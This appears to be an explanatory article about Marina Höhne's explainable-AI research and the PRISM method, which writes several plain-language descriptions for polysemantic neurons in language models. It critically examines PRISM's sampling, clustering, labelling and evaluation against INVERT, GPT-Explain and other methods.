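# Marina Höhne and PRISM: describing neurons that respond to several concepts

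## Höhne's research and the problem of giving a neuron one label

PRISM (Polysemantic FeatuRe Identification and Scoring Method) describes in plain language what the individual neurons of a language model respond to. Earlier methods wrote one short description per neuron. PRISM writes several, because many neurons respond to unrelated things. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* and presented it at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

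Marina Höhne, a professor at the University of Potsdam, is sixth of the seven authors on the PRISM paper. Laura Kopf is first and Oliver Eberle is last, both of TU Berlin. In machine learning, this order usually means that the first author did most of the work and the last supervised it, so it would be wrong to call PRISM Höhne's invention. But it continues a line of research she has led since 2020 on explaining neural networks and checking the explanations, and her project Explaining 4.0 helped fund it.

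### Why one neuron responds to several things

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes it through a stack of layers, each with thousands of neurons. A neuron is a unit that outputs one number, called its activation, for each token. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, count a neuron as active when its activation is positive.

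Many neurons respond to more than one concept, which makes a network harder to describe. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a neuron that responds to one concept monosemantic.

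The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by assigning each concept to a combination of neurons and letting the combinations overlap. Suppose a layer has only two neurons but must represent three concepts. City names activate the first neuron, dates activate the second, and program code activates both. Later layers can distinguish the concepts because each produces a different pattern of activation (1 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 1). But the first neuron responds to both cities and code, and someone who studies it alone will not find anything the two have in common. Another drawback is that an input containing both a city and a date produces the same pattern as code. If each concept is rare, such collisions are also rare, and the benefit of representing more concepts outweighs the errors they cause.

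Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, worked this out in very small artificial networks. They were fairly confident that superposition also occurs in real models, but much less sure about the finer geometry they had found. Neurons in the early layers of language models are extremely polysemantic, which is some evidence for superposition because their theory predicts this in layers that handle many rare concepts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, suggests picturing a polysemantic network as a compressed version of a larger one in which each neuron has a single concept. Researchers have observed polysemantic neurons, but superposition is only the leading hypothesis about why they exist.

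One response is to describe units that are cleaner than neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an added network that researchers train on the activations of one layer. It represents those activations with a much larger number of units, and it is trained to keep nearly all of them at zero for any given input while still reconstructing the original activations from the rest. In the example above, a successful SAE would have three units, one each for cities, dates and code. The technique works at scale, and OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) reports 16 million such units from one model. However, Feldhus and Kopf cite negative results from 2025, in which SAEs did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train to detect a concept chosen beforehand. SAE units also may not each stand for one concept, and Kopf and colleagues point out that many descriptions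 of them still mix several. The labelling problem therefore applies to SAE units as well as neurons, and the word *feature* covers both.

### Höhne and Explaining 4.0

Höhne studied technomathematics in Aachen and Berlin, worked on the control of artificial limbs at the manufacturer Ottobock, and finished a doctorate on explainable AI at TU Berlin in 2017, according to *Boost for Data Science in the Bioeconomy* from the Leibniz Institute for Agricultural Engineering and Bioeconomy (ATB) in Potsdam. In 2020 she founded a research group at TU Berlin, the Understandable Machine Intelligence (UMI) Lab, with two million euros from the German research ministry. In November 2022 she became head of ATB's data science department and professor of Digital Bioeconomy at the University of Potsdam in a joint appointment, and the lab moved to ATB with her. Her publication list at ATB therefore includes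 work on leaf tracking, fermentation and edible insects as well as neural networks.

Höhne argues for explaining AI mostly on grounds of safety. In 2021 she was a junior fellow at BIFOLD, the Berlin AI institute, which interviewed her for *Intelligent machines also need control*. She argued there that people should understand a model's behaviour before using it in safety-critical fields such as medicine and autonomous driving. She repeated the point almost word for word when she joined ATB a year later.

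Heatmaps, a familiar kind of explanation, mark the parts of one input that counted most towards one decision. A heatmap can show, for example, whether a dog's nose or ear led an image classifier to its answer. Höhne said in the interview that no single method yet gave a holistic understanding of how a model behaves. Heatmaps fall short of that because a heatmap of one dog does not show what the model will do with the next dog, and it marks a place in the picture without identifying what the network detected there.

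Her group tried to get more out of heatmaps by using Bayesian neural networks. In practice, this means generating many versions of a model with slightly different parameters, making a heatmap for each and pooling them. The pooled heatmap marks pixels strongly if all the versions rely on them and faintly if only some do, so a doctor could see where the model is uncertain. Höhne still works on uncertainty, and wrote a 2026 conference paper with Mikriukov and Montavon titled *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*.

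Explaining 4.0, which ran from September 2020 to the end of 2025, aimed instead for *global* explanation, an account of what a model has learned in general and what its internal parts do. The final report on *Explaining 4.0* by the University of Potsdam and ATB, the most recent statement of Höhne's programme, presents global methods as a contribution to holding algorithms accountable. It gives about as much room to testing explanations as to producing them, because an explanation can look sensible and be wrong, and there is no ground truth to check it against. Anyone can compare a classifier's answer with the label on the photograph, but nobody has a correct explanation of the classifier to compare a proposed one with.

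Two of the group's results show that the worry is practical. In climate research, a comparison led by Philine Bommer, later a co-author of PRISM, examined how strongly the choice of explanation method can affect what scientists conclude from a model. The second result is about feature visualization, a global technique that explains a neuron by showing an image that activates it as strongly as possible. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2025), by Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, showed that someone can tamper with these images while the model goes on behaving as before. An auditor who relied on the images could then approve a model on false grounds. This result counts against global explanations, the kind that Höhne's project set out to develop, so they need testing just as heatmaps do.

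### INVERT: a label from a fixed list

A person looking at a visualization must also work out how the image relates to the neuron. In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023), Bykov, Kopf and colleagues aimed to name the concept directly. Höhne is the paper's last author, and Explaining 4.0 partly funded it. Their method, INVERT, works on image models.

INVERT needs images that people have already labelled. The paper mostly uses 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, 50 from each of 1,000 classes. The researchers add 473 broader categories, such as "motor vehicle", to these classes. They then run every photograph through the network and record the activation of the neuron they want to explain.

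They then measure how well each label fits, using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Despite the name it has a simple meaning. Take one image that has the label and one that lacks it, and check which of the two activates the neuron more. Then do this for every possible pair:

AUROC = (pairs in which the image with the label has the higher activation) ÷ (all pairs)

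For a single ImageNet class there are 50 × 49,950 pairs, or about 2.5 million. An AUROC of 1 means every image with the label activates the neuron more than every image without it, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC depends only on the order of the activations, not their size.

A single label often covers only part of what a neuron detects, so INVERT also combines labels into formulas with AND, OR and NOT. The formula "dog" OR "llama" is true of every image that shows either animal. Because testing every possible formula would take far too long, INVERT keeps only the few best formulas of a given length, adds one more label to each, and keeps the best of the results. It repeats this until the formulas reach a length set by the user.

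Left to itself, the search tends to settle on very narrow labels, because a neuron usually separates one small class from everything else better than it separates a broad category. Users can therefore require that the formula apply to some minimum share of the images. For one neuron in ResNet18, a standard image classifier, Bykov and colleagues got three different answers by raising that minimum:

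| Formula | Share of images it covers | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.96 |
| recreational vehicle OR truck AND NOT pickup | 0.7% | 0.92 |
| public transport OR motor vehicle AND NOT car | 1.6% | 0.82 |

All three are reasonable descriptions of a neuron that detects large vehicles. Which one the neuron gets depends on a setting the user picks, so a neuron's label is partly a matter of choice even when the neuron is not polysemantic.

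The last step is a significance test. The AUROC is equivalent to the statistic of the Mann–Whitney U test, a standard test of whether one group of numbers tends to be higher than another. INVERT can therefore report a p-value, the probability of a separation at least this large if the label had nothing to do with the neuron. For one neuron, a deliberately poor label got a p-value of 0.35, while all of INVERT's own labels stayed below 0.005. This comparison is somewhat biased in INVERT's favor, because INVERT chooses its label by searching more than a thousand candidates and their combinations, and a label chosen that way reaches a low p-value more easily than one fixed in advance.

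A better check uses neurons whose meaning is known, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, where each neuron corresponds to one class. On the 1,000 output neurons of ResNet18, INVERT found the right class for 73.2%, against 19.2% for Network Dissection, an older method. On two other classifiers, INVERT reached 82.2% and 86.9%, and Network Dissection again stayed below 20%. Part of that gap probably comes from the data, since Network Dissection needs exact outlines of the objects and the researchers had only rectangular boxes. On two models trained to outline objects, the methods were close, with 98.8% against 95.1% on one and a tie on the other.

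INVERT cannot find a concept that is missing from its list. It labelled one ResNet18 neuron "African chameleon". Bykov and colleagues already knew that models trained on ImageNet pick up on Chinese watermarks in the photographs, so they added 100 images with artificial watermarks, half of them Chinese and half Latin, and ran the search again. The label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUROC of 0.99. The same neuron was one of the three that contribute most to the class "carton", so the classifier was recognising cardboard boxes partly by the writing on the picture. Explanations are supposed to uncover hidden faults like this, but INVERT found it only because the researchers suspected it and supplied the missing label. *CoSy* (Kopf and colleagues, 2024), which describes the scoring procedure that PRISM later adapts to text, also names the labelled dataset as a constraint on INVERT.

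INVERT had thus already dropped the assumption that one dictionary word is enough to describe a neuron, since a formula such as "A OR B" admits two concepts. But the formula is still one label with one score, and it doesn't show whether A and B are related. "Trailer truck OR garbage truck" describes a neuron with one fairly broad concept, while "city name OR program code" would describe a neuron with two unrelated ones. A reader can tell these cases apart only by knowing what the words mean.

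### GPT-Explain: one free description per neuron

Language models made the list unnecessary. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe, in its own words, every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. The PRISM paper calls this method GPT-Explain.

For each neuron, the researchers collect text excerpts that activate it strongly. They give GPT-4 the tokens of these excerpts, each with the neuron's activation next to it, and ask for a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* quotes one such explanation, "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". To score an explanation, the researchers have GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations on given texts from the explanation alone, then compare the predictions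 with the real activations.

When a language model writes the description, no one has to label any data, and the description can use any words in the language. But this adds a source of error, because the description depends on a second model that nobody fully understands either. Feldhus and Kopf note that the wording changes with the prompt and the choice of model, and that language models tend to write summaries that are too broad.

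OpenAI acknowledged when it announced the work that the vast majority of the descriptions scored badly and that GPT-4 did worse than human explainers. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 of these neurons, and only a little over 1,000 got a description that scored 0.8 or more, where 1 is the top score. OpenAI suggested one possible reason, which is that a neuron might be highly polysemantic or its behaviour might be too complex for any short phrase to describe.

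Polysemanticity would cause problems in this procedure both when the excerpts are selected and when GPT-4 describes them. Suppose a neuron responds most strongly to city names and somewhat less to program code. If the strongest excerpts are all about cities, GPT-4 receives no code, and its description will be accurate about cities but omit code. If the excerpts contain both, GPT-4 has to fit them into one phrase, so it can either leave one out or use a phrase vague enough to cover both. A more capable explainer might write better phrases, but it would still have to write one description from the same excerpts.

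## How PRISM writes several descriptions for one neuron

PRISM collects text excerpts that activate a neuron, sorts them into five groups, and has a language model describe what the excerpts in each group have in common. The main example in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* is neuron 3815 in layer 47, the last layer of GPT-2 XL. OpenAI had listed this neuron as "possibly monosemantic", but PRISM gave it several quite different descriptions.

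### Sampling excerpts

The text comes from C4, a large, cleaned collection of English web pages. Kopf and colleagues cut longer texts and pad shorter ones with filler so that every excerpt is 512 tokens long. When GPT-2 XL processes an excerpt, neuron 3815 outputs one activation per token. PRISM averages these activations for each excerpt and ranks the excerpts by their averages.

PRISM then picks 1,000 excerpts at even intervals across the top 1% of the ranking. If there were a million excerpts, the top 1% would hold 10,000, and PRISM would take every tenth.

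Spacing the sample evenly across the whole top 1% means it can include weaker patterns. For the neuron that responds to cities and less strongly to code, the sample will include code if enough code excerpts rank in the top 1%. If they rank lower, perhaps because the web has so many pages about cities, PRISM will miss the code too.

Averaging over the excerpt underrates strong responses to rare words. If a neuron has an activation of 10 on one word and 0 on the other 511 tokens, its average is about 0.02. An excerpt that activates the neuron at only 0.1 on every token ranks higher, although the single strong response is probably better evidence of what the neuron detects.

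An excerpt at the 99th percentile could also activate the neuron far less than the strongest excerpt does, which would make the lower part of the sample mostly noise. Kopf and colleagues checked this in three layers of GPT-2 XL by dividing each neuron's activation at the 99th percentile by its maximum. No neuron in layers 0 and 20 had a ratio below 0.15. The ratios in layer 40 were generally lower, but none fell below 0.05. They conclude that extreme outliers are rare.

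I̶n̶ this is only partly reassuring.

A ratio of 0.05 means the weakest excerpts in the sample activate the neuron one-twentieth as strongly as the strongest excerpt does. Neuron 3815 is also in a later layer than the three measured, and the ratios were lowest in the latest of those three.

Their other reply is more convincing. Three of neuron 3815's groups have average activations of 0.42, 0.46 and 0.75, and each group's description reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on newly written texts. So the neuron does respond to the kinds of text in its weaker groups, although this example was hand-picked.

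Sampling can only find concepts that appear in the corpus. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly can suggest a single, simple concept in one dataset and a different one in another. Kopf and colleagues cite this work when listing PRISM's limitations.

Raffel and colleagues (2020), who built C4, removed every page containing a curly bracket to filter out program code, so PRISM could easily miss that the city-and-code neuron responds to code. Web pages also contain a lot of advertising, which may be why so many PRISM descriptions mention products, services and businesses.

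### Grouping them by topic

PRISM uses a sentence-embedding model, gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct, to turn each of the 1,000 excerpts into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It then sorts the vectors with k-means, a standard algorithm that divides data into a number of groups, k, chosen in advance. K-means starts with k provisional centres and assigns each excerpt to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its excerpts and reassigns the excerpts, repeating these two steps until the groups stop changing. In the main experiments k is 5, so a group has 200 excerpts on average.

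The embedding model receives only the text, with no information about which words activated the neuron. K-means therefore groups the excerpts by overall topic, while the neuron reacts to particular words. If a neuron responds to one word wherever it occurs, k-means may split its excerpts into recipes, sports reports and legal notices, and the neuron will appear to respond to several concepts.

This seems to have happened with an SAE feature from GPT-2 Small, which Kopf and colleagues present as an example of several meaningful patterns in one feature. One of its descriptions is a person's name containing "ib". Another is International Business Machines and cystic fibrosis, and both "IBM" and "fibrosis" contain the same two letters. A third combines financial institutions, people's names and terms for medical scans. The feature probably responds to the letters "ib", and the other descriptions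 name the topics of texts containing those letters.

Neuron 3815 may be a milder case. PRISM's published descriptions of it are:

| Description | Average activation of the group |
| --- | --- |
| Quantities, specifically numbers, and time periods | 0.46 |
| Personal experiences or opinions | 0.42 |
| Indefinite articles before nouns for events, times, groups, places and objects | 0.75 |

The group for indefinite articles ("a" and "an") has the highest activation, but articles are also common in the other two kinds of text, as in "a week" or "an hour" for time periods and "had a great time" for personal experiences. If the neuron mainly responds to articles in phrases like these, "possibly monosemantic" was a fair label. This could be tested by deleting the articles from some personal stories and checking whether the neuron stays active.

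Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, object that grouping texts by meaning is "not always sufficient" because it ignores what inside the model caused the activation. For each text, they instead record which units in earlier layers and which attention heads (the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another) contributed to the activation. They then group texts whose lists of contributors overlap.

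One feature they studied showed no clear pattern in its activations, but the contributing words showed that it responded to things the text had already mentioned or had marked with words such as "the", "this" or "former". Such references occur in texts on any topic, so an embedding model would be unlikely to group those texts together. However, the method was built for transcoders, which are added networks that imitate a layer's computation using sparse units. It would need adapting before it could replace PRISM's second step for ordinary neurons.

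K-means also returns five groups whether the neuron has one pattern or twenty. If there is only one, PRISM produces five similar descriptions, which its polysemanticity score is meant to detect. If there are more than five, some must share a group or be left out. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed number of descriptions may miss some of a feature's concepts, even the most important ones. They chose five as a compromise between detail and readability, and tested other values.

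Several later methods let the number vary. Lee, Kwon and colleagues, in *SPICE*, criticise the preset number as a manual rule of thumb and set it automatically for each neuron, though in image models. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, reverse the order of PRISM's steps. They first have GPT-4o write broad explanations of a neuron, then split these into single conditions, such as "activates when the symbol # appears", and group the conditions. Their grouping algorithm decides how many groups there are. *DUNE* (2026) describes a way to split a neuron into more specific subunits. The resulting numbers differ widely:

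| Method | What it was applied to | Groups or subunits for each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Golimblevskaia and colleagues | Transcoder features in four layers of Gemma 2 2B | 1.05 to 4.5 on average, depending on the layer |
| Liu and colleagues | Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5 to 5.5 on average |
| Liu and colleagues | Neurons in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B | 2.2 to 2.5 on average |
| *DUNE* | Three neurons in Gemma 3 270M | 19, 24 and 24 |

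These methods split different things in different models, so the table doesn't show how many concepts a typical neuron has. Choosing the number of descriptions automatically can also split concepts too finely. Liu and colleagues give one Llama neuron six explanations, all concerning program code, including one for the # that starts a Python comment and another for the beginning of a comment line. Still, the averages vary enough between layers and models that five is an arbitrary number for any particular neuron.

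### Labelling each group

For each group, PRISM gives Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, the 20 excerpts with the highest average activation. The labelling model therefore receives only 100 of the 1,000 sampled excerpts, which excludes many of the weakest ones. Square brackets mark each token whose activation is positive and in the top tenth for its excerpt, so an excerpt of 512 tokens can have up to about 51 in brackets.

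The prompt begins by describing Gemini as a meticulous AI researcher investigating a neuron. Gemini must find the pattern common to the excerpts, paying special attention to the bracketed words, which are listed with their activations before the texts. It must answer with a phrase rather than a full sentence. It should look for "overarching concepts" and may not simply list the bracketed words or quote from the texts.

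These rules favour readable descriptions but suit some neurons badly. The best description of a feature that responds to "ib" has to quote those letters, so Gemini had to break the rule to give it. The prompt also states that an activation can depend only on the words before the active word, but it depends on the active word too. The prompt provides no set response for a group without a common pattern, so Gemini has to write a description anyway.

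Some of the descriptions are lists of unrelated things. One, for an SAE feature in Gemma 2, reads "Home improvements, dental procedures, taxes, and savings accounts". Another, for a neuron in GPT-2 XL, includes the health benefits of avocado, teriyaki chicken wings, and the identification of blood parasites in reptiles. The group of texts behind such a list may mix several real patterns, or the neuron may respond to a small word they all share, which Gemini missed, naming their topics instead. The description alone does not show which explanation is right. A good score does not rule out the second, since the list about home improvements and dental procedures reached a perfect AUROC of 1.

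The quality of the descriptions also depends on the labelling model. Smaller models that Kopf and colleagues tried at first wrote poor or generic descriptions, though the open model Qwen3 32B later did about as well as Gemini. That helps anyone who wants to repeat the work, because Google withdrew Gemini 1.5 Pro around the end of the project and the researchers had to run some later experiments with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite.

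### Computing cost

The three steps together take about 9 minutes per feature on one Nvidia A100, a processor widely used for AI. At that rate, describing the 307,200 neurons that OpenAI described in GPT-2 XL would take about 46,000 GPU-hours, or more than five years on a single A100. A large run could probably be considerably faster, because one pass of the corpus through the model produces the activations of every neuron, so the sampling step could use the same pass for all of them.

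The language-model calls can be inexpensive. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a method that makes 13 calls per feature, at a cost of $0.006 with a small model and less than $0.13 with the most capable ones. Those figures cover only the calls, but PRISM also has to search a large corpus for each feature. Kopf and colleagues tested PRISM on about 60 features per model, 20 from each of three layers, which amounts to roughly nine hours of computing per model.

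## How accurate the descriptions are

Kopf and colleagues check PRISM's descriptions by having a language model write new texts that fit each description, then measuring whether the neuron responds to those texts. The procedure comes from *CoSy* (Concept Synthesis), which Kopf, Höhne and four others developed for image models.

### CoSy and generated pictures

Labelling methods for image models used to come with their own measures of success, which made them hard to compare. CoSy provides a common test, which checks whether a neuron responds to new pictures of whatever its label names. When a label can be any phrase, there may be no photographs to match it, so CoSy uses Stable Diffusion XL to generate the pictures, typically 50 per label. The network then processes these along with ordinary photographs. If the label is right, the generated pictures should activate the neuron more than the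 photographs do.

They first tried this on the output neurons of four image classifiers, whose correct labels are known. The correct label got an average AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99, and a randomly chosen one got between 0.44 and 0.49. So the procedure works when the label is a concrete object that a generator can draw.

They then compared labelling methods on neurons from six models, where the correct labels are unknown. INVERT had the highest AUROC on four of the six models and tied for highest on a fifth, with scores between 0.73 and 0.96. CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained to match images with text, did about as well. *CoSy* warns that INVERT has an advantage because it chooses its labels by AUROC. MILAN, which writes free-form descriptions, never scored above 0.65, and FALCON scored close to chance in a separate test on ResNet18.

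Some of MILAN's labels were phrases like "white areas" or "nothing", which an image generator can hardly draw. A low score can therefore mean either that the label is wrong or that the generator made poor pictures of it. The text version has the same ambiguity. CoSy is still used for image models, and *LINE* (2026), which describes a newer labelling method, uses it as a benchmark.

### The version for text

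For PRISM, Gemini 1.5 Pro writes ten texts for each description, each up to 512 tokens long. The comparison set is 1,000 random entries from Cosmopedia, a large collection of machine-written textbook passages, stories and articles. The researchers run both sets through the language model and average the feature's activation over each text. They then compute two scores. One is the AUROC, as in INVERT, but with fitting and random texts in place of images with and without the label. The other is the mean activation difference (MAD):

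MAD = (mean activation on fitting texts − mean activation on random texts) ÷ (standard deviation on random texts)

Ten fitting texts and 1,000 random ones make 10,000 pairs. Suppose nine of the fitting texts activate the neuron more than every random text does, and the tenth activates it more than only 400 of them do. The fitting text then has the higher activation in 9,400 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.94. If the fitting texts have a mean activation of 0.25, and the random ones have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05, MAD is 3.

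Unlike AUROC, MAD reflects the size of the differences, but a few extreme activations can distort it. In the final version of the paper, Kopf and colleagues report only the percentage of features with a positive MAD, so a tiny difference counts as much as a large one.

Neither score measures what a description leaves out. If a neuron responds to city names and program code, the description "city names" alone can reach an AUROC near 1, because the random texts rarely contain much code. This is a serious limitation for PRISM in particular, because finding the concepts that a single description omits does not raise its scores.

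### The comparison with other methods

Kopf and colleagues chose the 60 features in each of four models at random (59 in GPT-2 Small, where one lacked a description to compare with). In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the features are neurons. In GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 they are SAE features, and those for Gemma come from Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs. PRISM had five rivals, each with one description per feature:

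- MaxAct is a simple baseline that the researchers built themselves. It takes the five texts that activate a feature most, out of 10,000 from C4, and labels them with PRISM's prompt.
- GPT-Explain is OpenAI's method from 2023, with descriptions by GPT-4.
- Transluce-Explain comes from the research lab Transluce. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, released descriptions of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, written by a small model that they had trained for the job.
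- Neuronpedia is a website that publishes labels for SAE features. A language model usually writes them by looking for a common thread in the strongest examples, according to the LessWrong post *how a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature*.
- Output-Centric also uses a feature's effect on the model's output, such as which words become more likely when someone amplifies the feature.

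The table gives the average AUROC, followed by the percentage of features with a positive MAD. PRISM (max) counts only the best of a feature's five descriptions, and PRISM (mean) averages all five.

| Method | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-2 Small (SAE) | Gemma Scope (SAE) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MaxAct | 0.53 / 12% | 0.54 / 50% | 0.53 / 12% | 0.60 / 50% |
| GPT-Explain | 0.64 / 65% | – | – | – |
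| Transluce-Explain | – | 0.59 / 63% | – | – |
| Neuronpedia | – | – | 0.54 / 19% | 0.62 / 63% |
| Output-Centric | – | 0.55 / 58% | 0.57 / 22% | 0.58 / 47% |
| PRISM (mean) | 0.65 / 66% | 0.52 / 51% | 0.51 / 13% | 0.43 / 25% |
| PRISM (max) | 0.85 / 92% | 0.71 / 82% | 0.57 / 29% | 0.54 / 38% |

In the table, PRISM (max) is clearly ahead on GPT-2 XL and ahead on Llama. On GPT-2 Small it ties with Output-Centric on AUROC, and on Gemma Scope it scores below all three rivals, including the simple baseline, although the confidence intervals there overlap. These results support a weaker claim than the one in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, which says that PRISM (max) scores highest on every model except Gemma Scope, where it says Neuronpedia does slightly better. The slides for the NeurIPS presentation claim only that PRISM (max) outperforms GPT-Explain.

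The MaxAct entry for GPT-2 XL is almost certainly a mistake, because it is identical to the entry for GPT-2 Small, including the confidence interval. The exact percentage in both is 11.86, which is 7 out of 59, and only GPT-2 Small had 59 features (7 out of 60 would be 11.67%). MaxAct uses PRISM's own prompt, so a correct entry would have helped to show how much the sampling and grouping add on the model where PRISM does best. The comparison would still have been flawed, since the researchers ran MaxAct with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and PRISM with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

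### Five tries against one

PRISM (max) gets five tries at describing each neuron, and GPT-Explain gets one. Without that advantage, PRISM has almost no lead on GPT-2 XL, where PRISM (mean) scores 0.65 and GPT-Explain scores 0.64.

Kopf and colleagues ran several further tests on GPT-2 XL that help explain the 0.85. In some, they changed k, the number of groups and therefore of descriptions. In another, they gave each neuron five descriptions that PRISM had written for other neurons. They also had Gemini label groups of randomly drawn, shuffled texts.

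| Descriptions of each GPT-2 XL neuron | Average AUROC | AUROC of the best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM, k = 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| PRISM, k = 3 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| PRISM, k = 5 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| PRISM, k = 10 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Five written for other neurons | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Five written from random texts | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| GPT-Explain (one) | 0.64 | 0.64 |

When only the best of five descriptions counts, descriptions of the wrong neurons score 0.65, as high as GPT-Explain's single description of the right neuron. The baseline for PRISM (max) should therefore be about 0.65, not 0.5.

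PRISM (max) leads GPT-Explain by 0.21. About half of that lead, 0.11, is present when k is 1 and both methods give a single description. Grouping plays no part in that 0.11, so any real difference must come from how PRISM samples excerpts, its prompt or its labelling model, which is newer than the GPT-4 of 2023. The tests don't separate these. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.66 to 0.83 for PRISM and 0.56 to 0.73 for GPT-Explain, overlap, so some or all of the 0.11 could be chance. Comparing the two methods neuron by neuron would test this more precisely.

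The other 0.10 appears when PRISM is scored on the best of five descriptions instead of on one. But picking the best of five adds 0.13 even when the descriptions belong to other neurons. The two gains aren't strictly comparable, because a score that is already high has less room to rise. Still, selection alone could account for the whole 0.10. A fairer test would have let GPT-4 write five descriptions per neuron too, and scored the best one.

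Kopf and colleagues think that increasing k, the number of groups, isolates more specific patterns, which improves the best description, but also splits coherent patterns into fragments, which lowers the average. They may be right, but the best score would tend to rise with k even if the extra descriptions were worthless, because there are more to choose from. The average doesn't have this bias, and it falls with each increase in k. On this test, someone who wants one reliable description of a GPT-2 XL neuron does best with k = 1, which skips the grouping that distinguishes PRISM from earlier methods.

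Using the max is defensible. K-means makes five groups even if a neuron has only one pattern, so the average penalises PRISM for groups that correspond to nothing in the neuron. Users can also run the scoring themselves, at about three minutes per feature, and throw out the descriptions that fail. But the max doesn't measure the other four descriptions, which are what PRISM adds.

The descriptions still capture something about their neurons. PRISM's own descriptions average 0.65, against 0.52 for descriptions of other neurons, and the confidence intervals (0.61 to 0.69 and 0.48 to 0.57) don't overlap. Descriptions written from the quarter of excerpts with the lowest activations average 0.53, barely better than descriptions of the wrong neuron. Those written from the top quarter average 0.65, the same as those from the top 1% that PRISM normally uses, so the precise cut-off seems to matter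 little, at least for this score.

For Llama, the average of 0.52 is hardly better than guessing, and PRISM leads only when the best description is picked. If picking the best adds about as much as it did for the mismatched descriptions in GPT-2 XL, the baseline for PRISM (max) would be around 0.65, and its score of 0.71 would be a small improvement.

### Changing the model that writes the test texts

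The scores also depend heavily on which model writes the ten texts. Kopf and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 XL test with three other models as writers, keeping the descriptions the same:

| Writer of the test texts | PRISM (max) | PRISM (mean) | GPT-Explain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Phi-4 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

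The fall from 0.85 to 0.58 is larger than "slightly lower" suggests, which is how the PRISM paper describes the new scores. Only PRISM (max) keeps its rank, although the paper stresses that the ranking of the methods stays the same. PRISM (mean) drops below GPT-Explain with all three other writers, though by no more than 0.03. The confidence intervals of PRISM (max) and GPT-Explain now overlap in every case.

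Gemini agreeing with itself probably explains little of the drop in scores when another model writes the texts, and the texts themselves are the likelier cause. Gemini wrote both the descriptions and the texts in the original test, so it could have read its own vague phrases the way it had meant them. But when Qwen3 32B wrote the descriptions and the rest of the setup stayed the same, PRISM again scored 0.85 (max) and 0.65 (mean). Descriptions by Phi-4 and DeepSeek R1 did only a little worse. GPT-Explain's scores also fall when another model writes the texts, even though GPT-4, not Gemini, wrote its descriptions.

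The confidence intervals support this. With Qwen3 as the writer, the interval for PRISM (max) runs from 0.46 to 0.69. An average over 60 neurons can only be that uncertain if most of the individual scores are close to 0 or 1. Many neurons must therefore have scored near 0 even on their best description, which means that nearly all of the 50 texts written for such a neuron activated it less than nearly all of the random texts did. If a description were simply wrong, its texts should be unrelated to the neuron and score around 0.5.

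The likely explanation is that some neurons respond to a general difference between Qwen3's texts and the Cosmopedia entries, such as length or style. The prompt makes this more likely, because it specifies ten "sentences" of 512 words each. Hardly any real sentence is that long, so some models may write one ordinary sentence and others a long passage. A better comparison set would be texts the same model wrote, with the same prompt, for the descriptions of other neurons. Length and style would then be about the same in both sets, and only the content would differ.

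### Why the test suits SAE features badly

PRISM's scores are much lower for SAE features than for neurons. Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons yield more reliable interpretations, and see this as further evidence for recent doubts about SAEs. But part of the difference may come from the test.

An SAE feature has an activation of exactly zero on most text. Suppose a feature is active on three of the ten texts that fit its description and on none of the 1,000 random texts. If each fitting text is paired with each random text, the fitting text has the higher activation in 3,000 pairs, and the other 7,000 pairs are ties at zero. The published formula counts only the 3,000, so the AUROC would be 0.30, worse than guessing, even though the feature responded only to fitting texts. Standard software counts each tie as half, which gives 0.65.

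The published results fit the second rule, which counts ties as half. With MaxAct's descriptions, only 7 of the 59 features in GPT-2 Small had a positive MAD, yet the average AUROC was 0.53. If ties counted as zero, the many features that stayed inactive would score close to 0 and pull the average far below 0.53. Under the second rule, 52 features at about 0.5 and 7 at about 0.75 would average 0.53.

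Most of the SAE scores for GPT-2 Small therefore probably come from features that the ten texts hardly activated. Such a score is poor evidence about the feature, because the description may be wrong, or it may be roughly right but so broad that none of the ten texts happens to include the particular word that activates the feature. More texts would help, and so would descriptions that name the word, but PRISM's prompt discourages such specific descriptions.

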